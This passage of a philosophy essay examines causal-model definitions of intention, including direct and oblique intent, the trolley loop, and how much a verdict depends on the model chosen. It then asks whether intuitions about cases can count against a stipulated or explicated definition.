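In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton derives requirements for a definition of intent from criminal law instead of psychology or moral theory. One practical reason is that programmers are safer from legal action if their idea of intent resembles the one courts use. Ashton also shares a worry that it would be undemocratic for programmers to impose their own idea on the law.

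Ward and colleagues check their definition against the seven requirements in the final list. The assessment in the last column of the table is slightly more cautious than theirs.

| Requirement | Example | Does Ward and colleagues' definition meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent foresaw that its action could cause the result | Nobody intends a freak accident | Yes |
| The result can be unlikely | An assassin fires from so far away that he will probably miss | Yes |
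| What matters is the agent's own view of causes and risks | A bomber does not know that the police have sold him a fake bomb | Yes |
| Intent does not depend on success | A real bomb fails to explode | Yes, with an extra step |
| Whoever intends an end intends the necessary means | A man bribes a mayor in order to expose corruption | Yes |
| Near-certain side effects can count as indirectly intended | Passengers die when someone bombs a plane for the insurance | No |
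| Intending a future result requires commitment to the future acts | A carjacker is ready to kill if the driver keeps the keys | Yes, for a fixed policy |

The assassin example shows that an unlikely result can be intended. If he has one chance in a thousand of hitting, values the death at 10,000 and counts the trouble of shooting as −1, shooting is worth 9. If the victim were guaranteed to die anyway in the one setting where the shot hits, not shooting would be worth 10, more than shooting. So he intentionally causes the death if he hits.

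If he misses, however, he hasn't caused a death, so he can't have caused one intentionally. Ward and colleagues say that their definition meets the fourth requirement because intent depends on the agent's model and not on reality. This is right, but only with an additional rule that an agent intended an outcome if it would intentionally cause that outcome in some setting it thought possible. The earlier definition covers failed attempts without such a rule.

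The carjacker is the defendant in *Holloway v. United States*, who argued that he had no intent to kill, because he had threatened to kill people only if they refused to hand over their keys. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, although other courts have held that conditional intent was not enough for certain crimes. A definition that assigns intentions to settings suits such cases well. If the carjacker's policy is to kill any driver who refuses, one can ask what he would intentionally cause in a setting where a driver refuses, even if every driver complies.

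But Ward and colleagues model only one decision, the choice of a policy, and leave agents who decide repeatedly to future work. A program that no longer learns is committed to its policy, but a person can reconsider when the driver refuses, and the definition cannot represent whether he would.

These requirements are not fully independent of ordinary intuition. English courts have long declined to define intent for juries. Lord Bridge held in 1985 that judges should normally avoid explaining the word and "leave it to the jury's good sense". So when a definition matches the law, it may partly be matching jurors' intuitions after lawyers have argued over the difficult cases.

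### Near-certain side effects

Ward and colleagues deliberately leave out the sixth requirement because they aim to capture what lawyers call *direct intent*, which covers an agent's purposes and means. *Oblique* or *indirect intent* covers side effects that the agent knew to be almost certain. Under the standard direction to English juries, which comes from *R v Woollin*, jurors may not infer the necessary intention unless they are sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and that the defendant realised it. The American Model Penal Code, which many states have adopted in part, treats such side effects as caused "knowingly", which is one level below "purposely".

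The law recognises oblique intent so that a defendant cannot escape a murder charge by saying that the deaths were only a side effect. This reason concerns liability, not the meaning of "intend". In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that legal intent has never been simply a report of an inner mental state. They call it a "normative tool" that courts use to allocate blame and manage risk, and sometimes fictionalise. If they are right, a definition that omits oblique intent is defective for use in court, but the omission is no evidence that the definition misdescribes what agents aim at. Foot's oil merchants, for example, did not aim at anyone's death, but a court has good reason to treat them as murderers.

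In 2021, before Ward and colleagues' paper, Ashton had already extended Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to oblique intent. The extension begins with an agent who directly intends some outcome *y* by doing *a*. The agent obliquely intends a separate outcome *x* if, for a threshold *C* between 0 and 1, either

(a) P(*x* given *a*) > *C*, or

(b) P(*x* given *a* and *y*) > *C*.

P stands for the agent's own probabilities. In the plane example, the owner directly intends the payout and the explosion, and is certain that the explosion will kill everyone on board. The deaths meet both conditions at any threshold.

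Clause (b) covers unreliable bombs. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers' deaths are too unlikely to satisfy clause (a) at any threshold a court would use. But the owner gets the payout only if the bomb explodes and kills the passengers, so the probability in clause (b) is 1 and the owner obliquely intends the deaths. Without this clause, a bomber could reduce his liability by using a less reliable bomb. The clause follows a proposal by the Law Commission, the body that reviews English law, to ask what would happen if the defendant succeeded in his purpose.

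Ashton points out that the two clauses do not refer to utilities, so a court would not have to work out how much the owner minded the deaths. But the owner must first directly intend something, and that depends on utilities. With the values used earlier (100 for the payout, −50 for the deaths and 1 for going shopping), planting the unreliable bomb is worth 0.015 × (100 − 50) = 0.75, less than shopping. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an owner who plants it anyway intends no outcome at all, so under the extension the owner does not obliquely intend the deaths either. With a payout of 1,000, planting is worth 14.25, and the owner obliquely intends the deaths again.

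The formula also counts too many outcomes as obliquely intended. Ashton notices that it makes the owner obliquely intend not to go shopping, and calls this slightly strange but unimportant. A more serious problem is that neither clause requires the agent's action to make any difference to *x*. If the model included a second plane that was sure to land safely whatever the owner did, the owner would obliquely intend its safe landing. Ward and colleagues found the same fault in the earlier definition of direct intent. Ashton's wording in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* requires the action or the intended result to cause the side effect, and adding that condition to the formula would fix the problem.

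The draft of that article has the opposite problem, because its definition of direct intent is so broad that it includes side effects. Under one clause, an agent aims at a foreseeable result if other available actions were less likely to cause it. The owner could have gone shopping instead, which is less likely to kill the passengers, so the owner would directly intend their deaths. Few results would then count as only obliquely intended. Ashton later replaced this clause with a counterfactual test.

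Some near-certain harms should not lead to a conviction under any threshold. Suppose a father throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause terrible injuries but that the fire would kill the child. If a model has separate variables for survival and injury, the father directly intends the child's survival and obliquely intends the injuries. The legal scholar J. C. Smith proposed that a person does not obliquely intend a result that it is his purpose to avoid. This rule protects the father from a charge of intending death if the child dies in the fall, but it does not clearly protect him from a charge of intending the injuries. For a surgeon who must injure a patient to save the patient's life, Ashton turns to the doctrine of double effect and the legal defence of necessity, which are outside the theory of intent.

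The trolley driver would also need a defence of this kind, unless he has enough doubt that the man on the side track will die. If he thinks the man has a one in five chance of finding a foothold, he puts the probability of death at 0.8. That is below a threshold of 0.95, so he does not intend the death even obliquely.

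## How the verdict changes when the model changes

Whether the driver obliquely intends the man's death can depend on his doubts about the foothold. On the ordinary side track, the death is a side effect for any agent who prefers fewer deaths, so such an agent does not directly intend it. On a slightly different track, whether the agent directly intends the death depends on how many variables the modeller uses.

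### The loop

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take the loop case from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In this case, the side track rejoins the main track before the five people, and one man stands on the side track. If the agent pulls the lever, the trolley hits the man, which kills him and stops the trolley. If he were not there, the trolley would go round the loop and kill the five.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner model this in two ways. One model has separate variables for the hit and the death:

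*TH* = *A* (the trolley hits the man if the agent pulls the lever)

*D* = *TH* (the man dies if the trolley hits him)

*TS* = *TH* (the trolley stops in time if it hits him)

The other model has no variable for the hit:

*D* = *A*

*TS* = *D*

If each death counts as −1, pulling the lever is worth −1 in both models. The table shows the value of not pulling it if a given outcome will happen anyway.

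| Outcome that will happen anyway | Not pulling, separate variables | Not pulling, one variable |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | −5 |
| The trolley hits the man | −1 | (no such variable) |
| The man dies | −6 | −1 |
| The trolley stops in time | 0 | 0 |

When the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends the hit, and the death is a side effect. If the trolley were going to hit the man anyway, it would kill him and stop, so the agent would have no reason to pull the lever. If the man were going to die anyway, say of a heart attack, the trolley would still kill the five unless the agent pulled the lever, so the agent would still pull it.

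In the other model, the trolley stops whenever the man dies. If he were going to die anyway, the five would be safe and the agent would leave the lever alone. The agent therefore intends the death. (Both verdicts depend on a tie at −1, as in the case of the bomber on the side track.)

The two models give different verdicts even though the track, the trolley and the agent's wishes are the same in both. This is why Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call intention "very much model dependent". They suggest that the single variable is appropriate if the agent "cannot even imagine" hitting the man without killing him.

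Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same reversal. In the loop case, the agent is sure what will happen, so there is only one setting and a contextual intervention is the same as an ordinary one. The sums are therefore those in the table.

### The problem of closeness

The reversal affects whether the doctrine of double effect permits pulling the lever. As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner state the doctrine, an action is permissible if the agent intends its good effects, does not intend its bad effects as an end or a means, and the good outweighs the bad. If the bad effect is the man's death, pulling the lever passes this test in the model with separate variables and fails it in the other.

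Moral philosophers knew of this difficulty long before it was put into causal models. Foot imagined a party of cavers trapped by rising water because a large man is stuck in the only way out. They have a stick of dynamite, and they might say that they intended only to blast him out of the opening and merely foresaw that he would die. Foot thought that defenders of double effect would rightly reject this excuse but would find it hard to explain where to draw the line. Some outcomes seem too *close* to what a person aims at to count as side effects, and there is no agreed measure of closeness. If the model has separate variables for clearing the opening and for the man's death, the excuse holds under the formal definitions, because the case has the same structure as the loop.

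The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that the problem also arises in what seems a clear case of intending deaths, that of a terror bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. The enemy only has to believe that the civilians are dead, so the bomber could claim that he would be just as happy if they merely seemed dead until the war was over.

Here the formal definitions do better. In the obvious model, the deaths cause the enemy to believe the civilians are dead, and that belief breaks the enemy's morale. If the civilians were going to die without the bomb, morale would break without it too, so by these definitions the bomber intends their deaths. This holds even if the modeller adds steps between the deaths and the collapse of morale. Adding a variable turns a harm into a side effect only when the harm is off the causal path to the agent's goal, as the man's death is in the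 loop case.

Warren Quinn proposed a principle in 1989 that avoids having to measure closeness. It applies when the agent deliberately involves the victim in something, expecting to gain from that involvement and foreseeing that it will harm him. On the loop, the principle applies in both models, because the agent intends either the hit or the death, and each is something that happens to the man. It doesn't apply on the ordinary side track, because hitting the man there, though certain, would save nobody. The reversal therefore doesn't change the verdict under Quinn's principle, but only because the principle doesn't depend on whether the agent intends the death.

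### A student with two goals

Sander Beckers suggested another example to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. If a student studies for an exam, she will get good grades, which will get her a job. She values the grades at 10, the job at another 10, and the trouble of studying at −1, so studying is worth 19 and not studying is worth 0.

If the good grades were certain anyway, the job would follow, and not studying would be worth 20. If only the job were certain, not studying would be worth 10. Making the grades certain is enough to remove the student's reason for studying, so the clause that requires a smallest set excludes the job. Under the definition, she intends to get good grades but not to get a job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think she intends both.

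They get that verdict by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her, which now carries the value of 10. Not studying would be worth 10 if only the accomplishment or only the job were certain, and 20 if both were. Neither is enough alone, so she intends both, as well as the grades that lead to them. Adding a variable here gives her another intention, whereas in the loop case it turned an intended outcome into a side effect.

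The simpler model has another odd consequence. If we vary the value of the grades, the student intends to get the job only if good grades are worth no more to her than the trouble of studying. So a student who cares nothing for grades studies to get the job. If she then takes enough pride in her grades that they outweigh the trouble of studying, she stops intending to get the job, although she wants it as much as ever. This looks like a fault in the definition as much as in the model, and changing the model to save the definition does not show which is faulty.

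### The choice of alternatives

Verdicts also depend on which alternatives the modeller puts in the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist, Daniel, who values each school or clinic he supports at 1. Programme 1 supports five schools and four clinics. Programme 2 supports two schools and five clinics. Either programme costs him 1 in overheads, so he chooses programme 1, which is worth 8, over programme 2, which is worth 6.

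| Support that is certain anyway | Programme 2 | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Five schools | 9 | 5 |
| Four clinics | 5 | 4 |
| Five schools and four clinics | 8 | 9 |

When the reference set contains both alternatives, Daniel would switch to programme 2 if the five schools were guaranteed. That guarantee is enough by itself to change his choice, so he intends to support schools but not clinics, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call a problematic result. When the reference set contains only doing nothing, neither guarantee alone would change his choice, so he intends to support both.

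The first verdict is a good explanation of why Daniel chose programme 1 over programme 2. Programme 2 would have supported more clinics, so he can't have preferred programme 1 for the sake of the clinics. But the verdict is a poor explanation of why he gave anything at all.

Ward and colleagues' verbal definition handles Daniel's case without a restricted list, because they compare every smaller set with the same alternative. When that alternative is doing nothing, Daniel needs both guarantees, whether or not programme 2 is on the list. Under this rule, a longer list can add intended outcomes but cannot remove any.

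A modeller can still remove one by shortening the list. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man chooses between two jobs that each pay $1,000, which is worth 5 to him. The first would also impress his girlfriend (worth 3), and the second would please his parents (worth 2). Working costs him 1. He takes the first job, which is worth a net 7.

If the default is not to work, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, because staying at home would be as good as working only if it also brought him both (5 + 3 = 8). If the default is the second job, perhaps because everyone expected him to take it, he intends only to impress his girlfriend. The second job would have paid him the same, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner regard the money as a given.

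Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also allow moral views to influence which options are on the list that the agent's choice is compared with. Suppose an agent can save Tom and Jim but ruin a pair of new shoes, save George and keep the shoes dry, or do nothing. Each life is worth 10 to the agent, ruined shoes −10.5, and the trouble of a rescue −1. Saving George is worth 9 and saving the other two is worth 8.5, so the agent saves George. If the list contains only doing nothing, the agent intends to save George but not to spare the shoes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want sparing the shoes to count as intended, so they add what society regards as the moral choice, saving Tom and Jim. That choice would be worth 19 if the shoes were safe anyway, which is more than saving George, so the agent now intends to spare the shoes. A complete list of options would have given the same result without any moral judgement,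 which is a reason to prefer complete lists where the definition can handle them.

The list of actions open to the agent is more basic. It determined whether the man with a gun to his head intended what he did, and it also determines which outcomes he intended. Suppose a robber threatens a cashier, who values handing over the money at −10 and being shot at −1,000. If refusing is on the list, the cashier hands over the money in order to stay alive, since he would have refused if his life had been safe anyway. If the modeller leaves refusing off the list because the cashier had no real choice, there is nothing to compare his action with, so he did not intend any outcome, not even his own survival. Nothing in that model explains why he handed over the money. The feeling that he had no choice is better treated as a reason not to blame him than as a fact about what he intended.

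### Conditions on a good model

Philosophers of causation have faced the same difficulty for longer. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) accept that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but they propose ways to criticise it. Once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, because the equations predict what interventions would do.

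A model needs enough variables to express the difference in dispute. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. In a model with variables only for the two throws and the shattering, nothing distinguishes the throws, so both count as causes. If the model also has variables for whose rock hits the bottle, only Suzy's throw counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, a model with a single variable for both the hit and the death is unfit to settle whether the agent in the loop case intended one without the other.

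Another condition is that the values of different variables should not be logically related. Martha cannot say "hello" loudly without saying "hello", so a model should not have a separate variable for each. The hit and the death can have separate variables, since a man can survive a hit or die without one. But the trolley cannot hit the man without hitting something, so the agent cannot use separate variables for those two descriptions and claim to have intended only that the trolley hit something.

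Halpern and Hitchcock also recommend checking whether the verdict changes as one adds variables. If it keeps switching, a lawyer could fairly object to any particular model in the series. If it settles, that is a strong reason to trust the model at which it does. In the loop case, once the model has separate variables for the hit and the death, one can add the man's injuries between them, or the friction that slows the trolley, and the death remains a side effect. In the student case, one can add a job interview after the grades, and she still intends to get the job. In both cases this test favours the richer model.

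Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that these conditions reduce the modeller's freedom without removing it. McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, argues that the conditions depend on what one takes to be possible. In one example, a switch controls two lamps, and a single piece of copper wire completes the circuit of one lamp or the other. If we hold the wiring fixed, the lamps can't both be on, so they should share a variable. If we allow for a second piece of wire, they can both be on, so they need separate variables. McDonald calls such a range of possibilities a *modal profile*.

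This argument can be extended to Foot's cavers. If we hold fixed what dynamite does to people at close range, nobody could be blasted out of the opening and live. That is a reason to represent the blasting and the death with one variable, in which case the cavers intend the death. If we allow for a miraculous survival, we should use two variables, and the cavers do not intend the death. The argument needs a limit, or it would merge every certain cause with its effect, including the pulling of the lever with the rescue of the five. Anyone who uses it has to say which facts may be held fixed, which is hardly easier than saying how close an effect must be to what someone intends before it counts as intended too.

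### Verdicts that survive a change of model

Another response is to look for a definition whose verdicts don't depend on such choices, as Gallow (2018) does for causation in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*. A correct model can represent a light as depending on a switch and leave out the filament, or represent a match as lighting when struck and leave out the oxygen. Gallow calls variables that can be left out in this way *inessential* and gives rules for identifying them.

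A theory is *model-invariant* if its verdicts stay the same when one removes inessential variables. To count as inessential, a variable that depends on others in the model must have exactly one direct cause and at most one direct effect. Its cause must not also directly affect its effect, and the equations that remain after its removal must still allow every variable to take each of its values. According to Gallow, the earlier theories of causation based on causal models are not model-invariant.

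Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention fails it too, as the student's case shows. Her sense of accomplishment has one direct cause, the grades, and no effects in the model, so it is inessential. If we remove it and give its value back to the grades, we return to the simpler model, in which she doesn't intend to get the job. (Gallow's rules do not mention utilities, so moving the value is an extra assumption, though a natural one.)

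In the loop case, by contrast, Gallow's rules do not allow a modeller to remove the hit, because it has two direct effects, the death and the stopping of the trolley. The shorter model, which omits the hit, has the equation *TS* = *D*, which implies that if someone intervened to keep the man alive, the trolley would run on. The fuller model implies that a man who survived the hit would still have stopped it. If the fuller model is correct, the shorter one is wrong, unless its *D* stands for the hit and the death together, in which case it is a new variable. A model-invariant definition could therefore still give opposite verdicts on the loop, because the two models describe different things.

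Invariance alone is also easy to achieve, since a definition by which nobody ever intends anything would be invariant. Gallow therefore requires a theory to agree with some widely shared judgements about causes as well. An invariant definition of intention would have to meet a similar requirement, and so would still rely on judgements about cases.

### Accepting relativity

One can also accept that there is no single right model. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a traffic engineer may blame an accident on the road's design, while a psychologist may blame it on the driver's recent break-up, and that both answers are reasonable.

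McDonald defends a more exact form of relativity. A pigeon called Alice pecks only at scarlet things, and lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. She sees a scarlet chip and pecks. Given how the factory works, she pecked because the chip was red, since any red chip there would be scarlet. But if we consider all the colours a chip could have, she didn't peck because it was red, since she would have ignored a crimson one. McDonald concludes that causation itself is relative to a modal profile. We choose which profile to consider, but we don't choose what causes what relative to it.

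The usual way to avoid making causation relative to a model is to say that one thing causes another, without qualification, if at least one apt model has that result. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, notes that the philosopher Ned Hall instead requires every apt model to have it. If both models of the loop are apt, the agent intends the death under the first rule but not under the second. Either rule helps only if we already know which models are apt.

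Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, objects that treating causal claims as relative to a model misses deeper facts about when competent speakers agree and disagree about causes. The objection seems stronger for intention than for causation. The engineer and the psychologist name different causes of the same accident, and both can be right because an accident can have two causes. But if one juror believes that the agent on the loop intended the man's death and another believes that he did not, they appear to contradict each other. Learning that each is right relative to some model won't help them reach a verdict.

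A relativist could reply that the jurors' question is incomplete until someone specifies which possibilities count. The reply is plausible for the man with two jobs. If someone asks whether he intended to earn $1,000, it is natural to ask whether they mean as opposed to not working or as opposed to taking the other job. It is less plausible for the loop, where neither juror would notice anything missing from the question.

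### The agent's own model

Intention seems to have one advantage over causation, because what someone intended depends on how that person saw the situation, while nobody's view of what caused an accident has special authority. The probabilities and utilities in the calculation are already the agent's own. Compagno (2024) makes the related point in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* that an observer can understand that someone turned on a stove to boil water only if the observer shares that person's causal model. If the agent's beliefs also determined the variables, there would be one right model for each agent.

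This often works for the loop case. The two models agree about everything the agent expects to happen. They differ over a case the agent doesn't expect, in which the trolley hits the man and he lives. Most adults would think that the trolley would still stop, because the man's body, not his death, stops it. For an agent with that belief, the model with separate variables is the right one, and the death is a side effect.

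However, an agent may have no beliefs about such details. Someone with two seconds to act may never have considered whether anyone could survive the hit. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's epistemic state cannot determine which variables to include, because they assume for simplicity that all the causal models the agent considers have the same variables. The modeller therefore has to choose the variables before assigning the agent's probabilities. The modeller could base that choice on what the agent would say on reflection, but then the model may contain a distinction that played no part in the decision.

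It is also odd for intention to depend so much on what an agent can imagine. Two agents might be equally certain that the hit will kill the man and equally sorry about it. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's suggestion, if just one of them cannot imagine him surviving the hit, only that agent intends his death. Foot's cavers could then improve their moral position by imagining a way for the man to survive. This might be acceptable in a description of how people plan, but it is a poor basis for deciding whom they may kill.

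The agent's beliefs don't settle the reference set either. The man with two jobs knows all his options and what each would lead to, yet what he intended still varies with the default.

Beddor and Goldstein, in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, include what the agent was deciding in their model. They treat intentions as answers to the practical question of what to do, and represent that question as a *decision problem*, which divides a range of possibilities into the courses of action the agent is choosing between. On their theory, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome matches one of those courses of action, or some combination of them, and occurs in every possibility that fits the agent's intentions.

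Beddor and Goldstein give the example of Carol, who intends to get drunk. She believes that she must buy alcohol first and that she will have a hangover afterwards. Her decision problem has four options, since she can buy or not buy, and drink or not drink. Buying corresponds to a combination of two options, so she can intend it. The hangover corresponds to no combination, so she does not intend it, although she is sure that it will come. Beddor and Goldstein require a decision problem to cover the necessary means to whatever it covers, but not the consequences, so their account correctly distinguishes means from side effects.

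A more reflective Carol might think about the hangover before deciding to drink anyway. If her options then include the hangover, she counts as intending it, which Beddor and Goldstein regard as the wrong result. They suggest listing everything she is considering and striking out whatever she doesn't believe will help to satisfy her desires overall. This keeps buying and drinking but removes the hangover. In the loop case, the same procedure would keep the hit and remove the death. But to draw up the list, they rely on "whatever is the most common sense way of characterizing" the agent's actions. If common sense treats blasting a man out of a cave and killing him as one act, the death stays on the cavers' list.

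The verdict also depends on which range of possibilities a decision problem should divide, which Beddor and Goldstein leave open. Suppose the range contains only what the agent believes possible, and the agent in the loop case is certain that the man will die if the trolley hits him and live if it doesn't. The death and the hit then occur in exactly the same possibilities, so the death matches an option whenever the hit does, and the agent intends it. If the range also contains possibilities in which the man survives the hit, the death matches no option and is a side effect. The loop verdict reverses as before, but this time without any change to the causal variables.

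*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) similarly objects that Beddor and Goldstein's theory still has the problem of side effects. It proposes describing decision problems more finely, by their subject matter, so that an agent who believes two outcomes always occur together can intend one without the other. Someone certain that the hit will be fatal could then intend only the hit. Foot's cavers could also intend only the blast, unless we can show that their decision was also about the man's death.

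## Whether an intuition can count against a stipulated definition

Few people would accept that Foot's cavers intend only the blast. An author whose definition gives that verdict could reply that the verdict can't be mistaken, because the definition merely fixes how to use a word. The reply rests on a short argument:

1. A stipulated definition is neither true nor false.
2. An intuition about a case can count against a definition only by showing that the definition is false.
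3. So no intuition can count against a stipulated definition.

If the argument is sound, agreement with intuition can't support a stipulated definition either.

### What a stipulation leaves open

Premise 1 is true of a bare stipulation, such as the one about raimexes. If Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had invented a verb, "to plim", and stipulated that agents plim whatever outcomes satisfy the clauses of their definition, the definition would be just as safe from counterexamples.

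But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer their definition as an ingredient of judgements about moral responsibility, and an invented verb makes it harder to reach such judgements. Consider someone who argues that the agent on the loop may pull the lever:

- The agent does not plim the man's death.
- An agent may cause a death for the sake of a greater good if the agent does not intend it.
- So the agent may cause the man's death.

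The conclusion follows only with a further premise, that anyone who does not plim a death does not intend it. This premise is true or false, and cases in which people are sure that someone intended a death without plimming it are evidence against it. Replacing "plim" with "intend" hides the need for the premise but does not support it. Authors who keep the ordinary word in order to draw conclusions about blame should therefore preserve some similarity between the new use and the old one, at least where blame depends on intention.

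They could try to avoid this obligation by arguing directly that plimming a harm is worse than causing it without plimming it. But they would probably have to defend that claim with moral judgements about cases, so they would still be using intuitions as evidence, though about blame rather than the meaning of a word.

Another problem with Premise 2 is that a definition can be bad without being false. *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) gives the example of "planet". When astronomers discovered Eris, an icy object more massive than Pluto, they had no accepted definition that settled whether it was a tenth planet. They then stipulated one that excludes both Eris and Pluto. Feeling sure that Pluto is a planet does not show this definition to be false, but astronomers would still have reason to drop it if it proved useless in their work. So whether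 an intuition can count against a definition depends on what the definition is for.

### Explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept with a more exact one *explication*, and set out four criteria for doing it well. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to take its place in most cases. It should be simple, and exact enough to have explicit rules for its use. It should also be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that it helps people state many general laws or theorems.

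Pinder discusses Carnap's example of physicists replacing "warmer", which depends on how things feel, with "temperature". What feels warmer usually has a higher temperature, thermometers provide exact rules for applying the new concept, and temperature appears in simple laws about gases.

Similarity to ordinary usage is only one of the four criteria for an explication, so an explication can overrule that usage. The everyday concept of a fish once included whales, but biologists excluded them because the narrower concept was more useful in their research. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, the criteria are all matters of degree, and no explication is the "correct" one, only more or less suitable for a given purpose.

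An explication can be a stipulation and still be judged by how closely it matches an ordinary concept. The philosopher Patrick Maher makes this point in *A Conception of Inductive Logic*, where he defines a mathematical function by stipulation, as an explication of one ordinary meaning of "probability". The stipulation has no truth value, but how closely the function resembles what people mean is a question of fact.

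How much similarity an explication needs depends on its purpose. Pinder draws on Jonah Schupbach's distinction between people who build concepts for a science and people who want to clarify a concept they already have. Those building concepts for a science should put fruitfulness before similarity, and those clarifying a concept should do the reverse. Shoham's database of intentions is closer to the first project, since a planner can use its records whatever people call them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is closer to the second, because they defend it with verdicts about cases. They also gave up simplicity for similarity when they complicated their rough idea to deal with Louis and his two victims.

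A single misfit with intuition doesn't refute either kind of project, because the concept could be fruitful enough to justify keeping it. Ward and colleagues' theorem that every intentionally caused outcome lies on a path to the agent's utility is the sort of general statement Carnap had in mind, and someone who found it useful enough might accept a few odd verdicts to keep it.

### Strawson's objection and Carnap's reply

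In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that to replace an everyday concept with a scientific one is "to change the subject" rather than to solve a philosophical problem. He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder argues that the objection is more careful than these remarks suggest. People use everyday concepts for many purposes, and philosophical problems arise from those uses. A concept built for a narrower purpose doesn't raise the same problems, so studying it need not solve them. For instance, the same object can feel warm to one person and cold to another, and a definition of temperature doesn't settle whether it follows that the object is really neither.

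Strawson listed pleading in court and appraising people's characters and actions among the non-scientific uses of language. Those are two of the main uses of "intention", so his objection applies to it at least as well as to "warm". He also held that a solution has to explain why people were puzzled. By that standard, someone who calculates that the cavers do not intend the man's death also has to explain why they seem to intend it.

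Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language. When a more exact language exposes the confusion, the old problem may disappear and leave a clearer one in its place. He compared ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is handy for many jobs but worse than a specialized tool at particular ones. In *Explication Defended* (2007), Maher agrees with Carnap that explication is a good method but finds this reply inadequate.

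For intention, the reply is partly right. "Did the agent in the loop case intend the man's death?" can be divided into two clearer questions. Would the agent still have pulled the lever if the trolley had been going to hit the man anyway? And would the agent have pulled it if the man had been about to die of a heart attack? People who disagree about the word "intend" can agree that the answer to the first question is no and the answer to the second is yes.

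Carnap had a success of this kind with "confirmation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several plausible principles about confirmation seemed to imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap distinguished evidence that makes a hypothesis probable from evidence that makes it *more* probable than before. Some of the principles concern the first kind of evidence and others the second, so the absurd conclusion no longer follows.

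But a juror or a moral philosopher also wants to know which of the two questions about the loop matters for blame, and no calculation in the model can settle that. Strawson's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who offers the definition as an answer without arguing that blame should follow it. One could answer the objection by showing that the new concept can serve the same purposes as the old one in courts and in moral appraisal. The two concepts would have to be similar in those uses, but not in every use.

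### How much a few examples can show

If similarity matters, examples are evidence, though possibly weak evidence. In *Actual Causation: A Stone Soup Essay*, Clark Glymour and colleagues (2010) discuss definitions of what caused what in a particular case, which philosophers test in the same way as definitions of intention. Someone proposes a definition, someone else finds a story in which it gives the wrong answer, and the definition changes. Glymour and colleagues object that this method generalises from a minute fraction of the possible cases.

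Some arithmetic shows how minute this share of the possible cases is. Suppose that an effect depends on *n* factors, each either present or absent. There are 2ⁿ combinations of factors. An equation has to specify whether the effect occurs for each combination, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible equations. For each equation, any of the combinations might be the actual one, and each choice gives a different case.

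| Factors | Combinations | Possible equations | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 | about 137 billion |

Many of these cases are trivial or mirror images of one another, but the table leaves out every model in which the factors affect each other.

Larger examples can also raise new puzzles. Glymour and colleagues devised one in which five people on a ranch vote on whether to stay at the campfire or go on a round-up. If the first two voters agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first voter dissents, the dissenter wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three for the campfire, so they all go on the round-up. Under a well-known definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl, applied to the obvious model, all five votes are causes of this result,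 including the three against it.

The essay also criticizes the diagrams philosophers use as nearly always ambiguous. Two arrows pointing at an effect show that both factors matter, but not how. Of the 16 equations for two factors, ten depend on both, and all ten have the same diagram. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, likewise notes that equations contain more information than a diagram.

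An equation can leave out details that affect how people judge causes. The same equation fits a story in which Suzy's and Billy's rocks arrive together and one in which Suzy's arrives first, but people judge the causes differently in the two stories. As Hitchcock puts it, examples told in ordinary language "don't wear a preferred model on their sleeve".

Glymour and colleagues also see no reason to think that philosophers' judgements about such cases show how people *ought* to judge. They found too little psychological research to tell whether philosophers' theories describe how people *do* judge.

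The worry about numbers seems worse for intention, because a model also has to include what the agent wants. Suppose an agent has one lever and there are two yes-or-no outcomes, where the lever may affect both outcomes and the first outcome may affect the second. This allows 64 possible pairs of equations. The lever and the outcomes can combine in eight ways, which the agent could rank in 40,320 different orders without ties. Together, the equations and rankings give about 2.6 million possible models, including the trolley case. If the models can also include probabilities, the number is infinite.

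The difficulty is smaller than this count suggests. For an agent who is certain of the equations and strictly prefers to pull the lever, the verdict of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition depends only on whether not pulling would become as good as pulling if one outcome were guaranteed, if the other were, and if both were. These three yes-or-no questions have at most eight combinations of answers, so a modest set of examples can test how the definition handles them.

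Such a set can't test the assumption that nothing else matters. People might give different verdicts on two cases with the same pattern because one side effect is harmful and the other is not. Testing this requires varying the harm and keeping the rest fixed, as Knobe did with the chairman. A carefully matched pair of stories can therefore be more informative than many unrelated ones.

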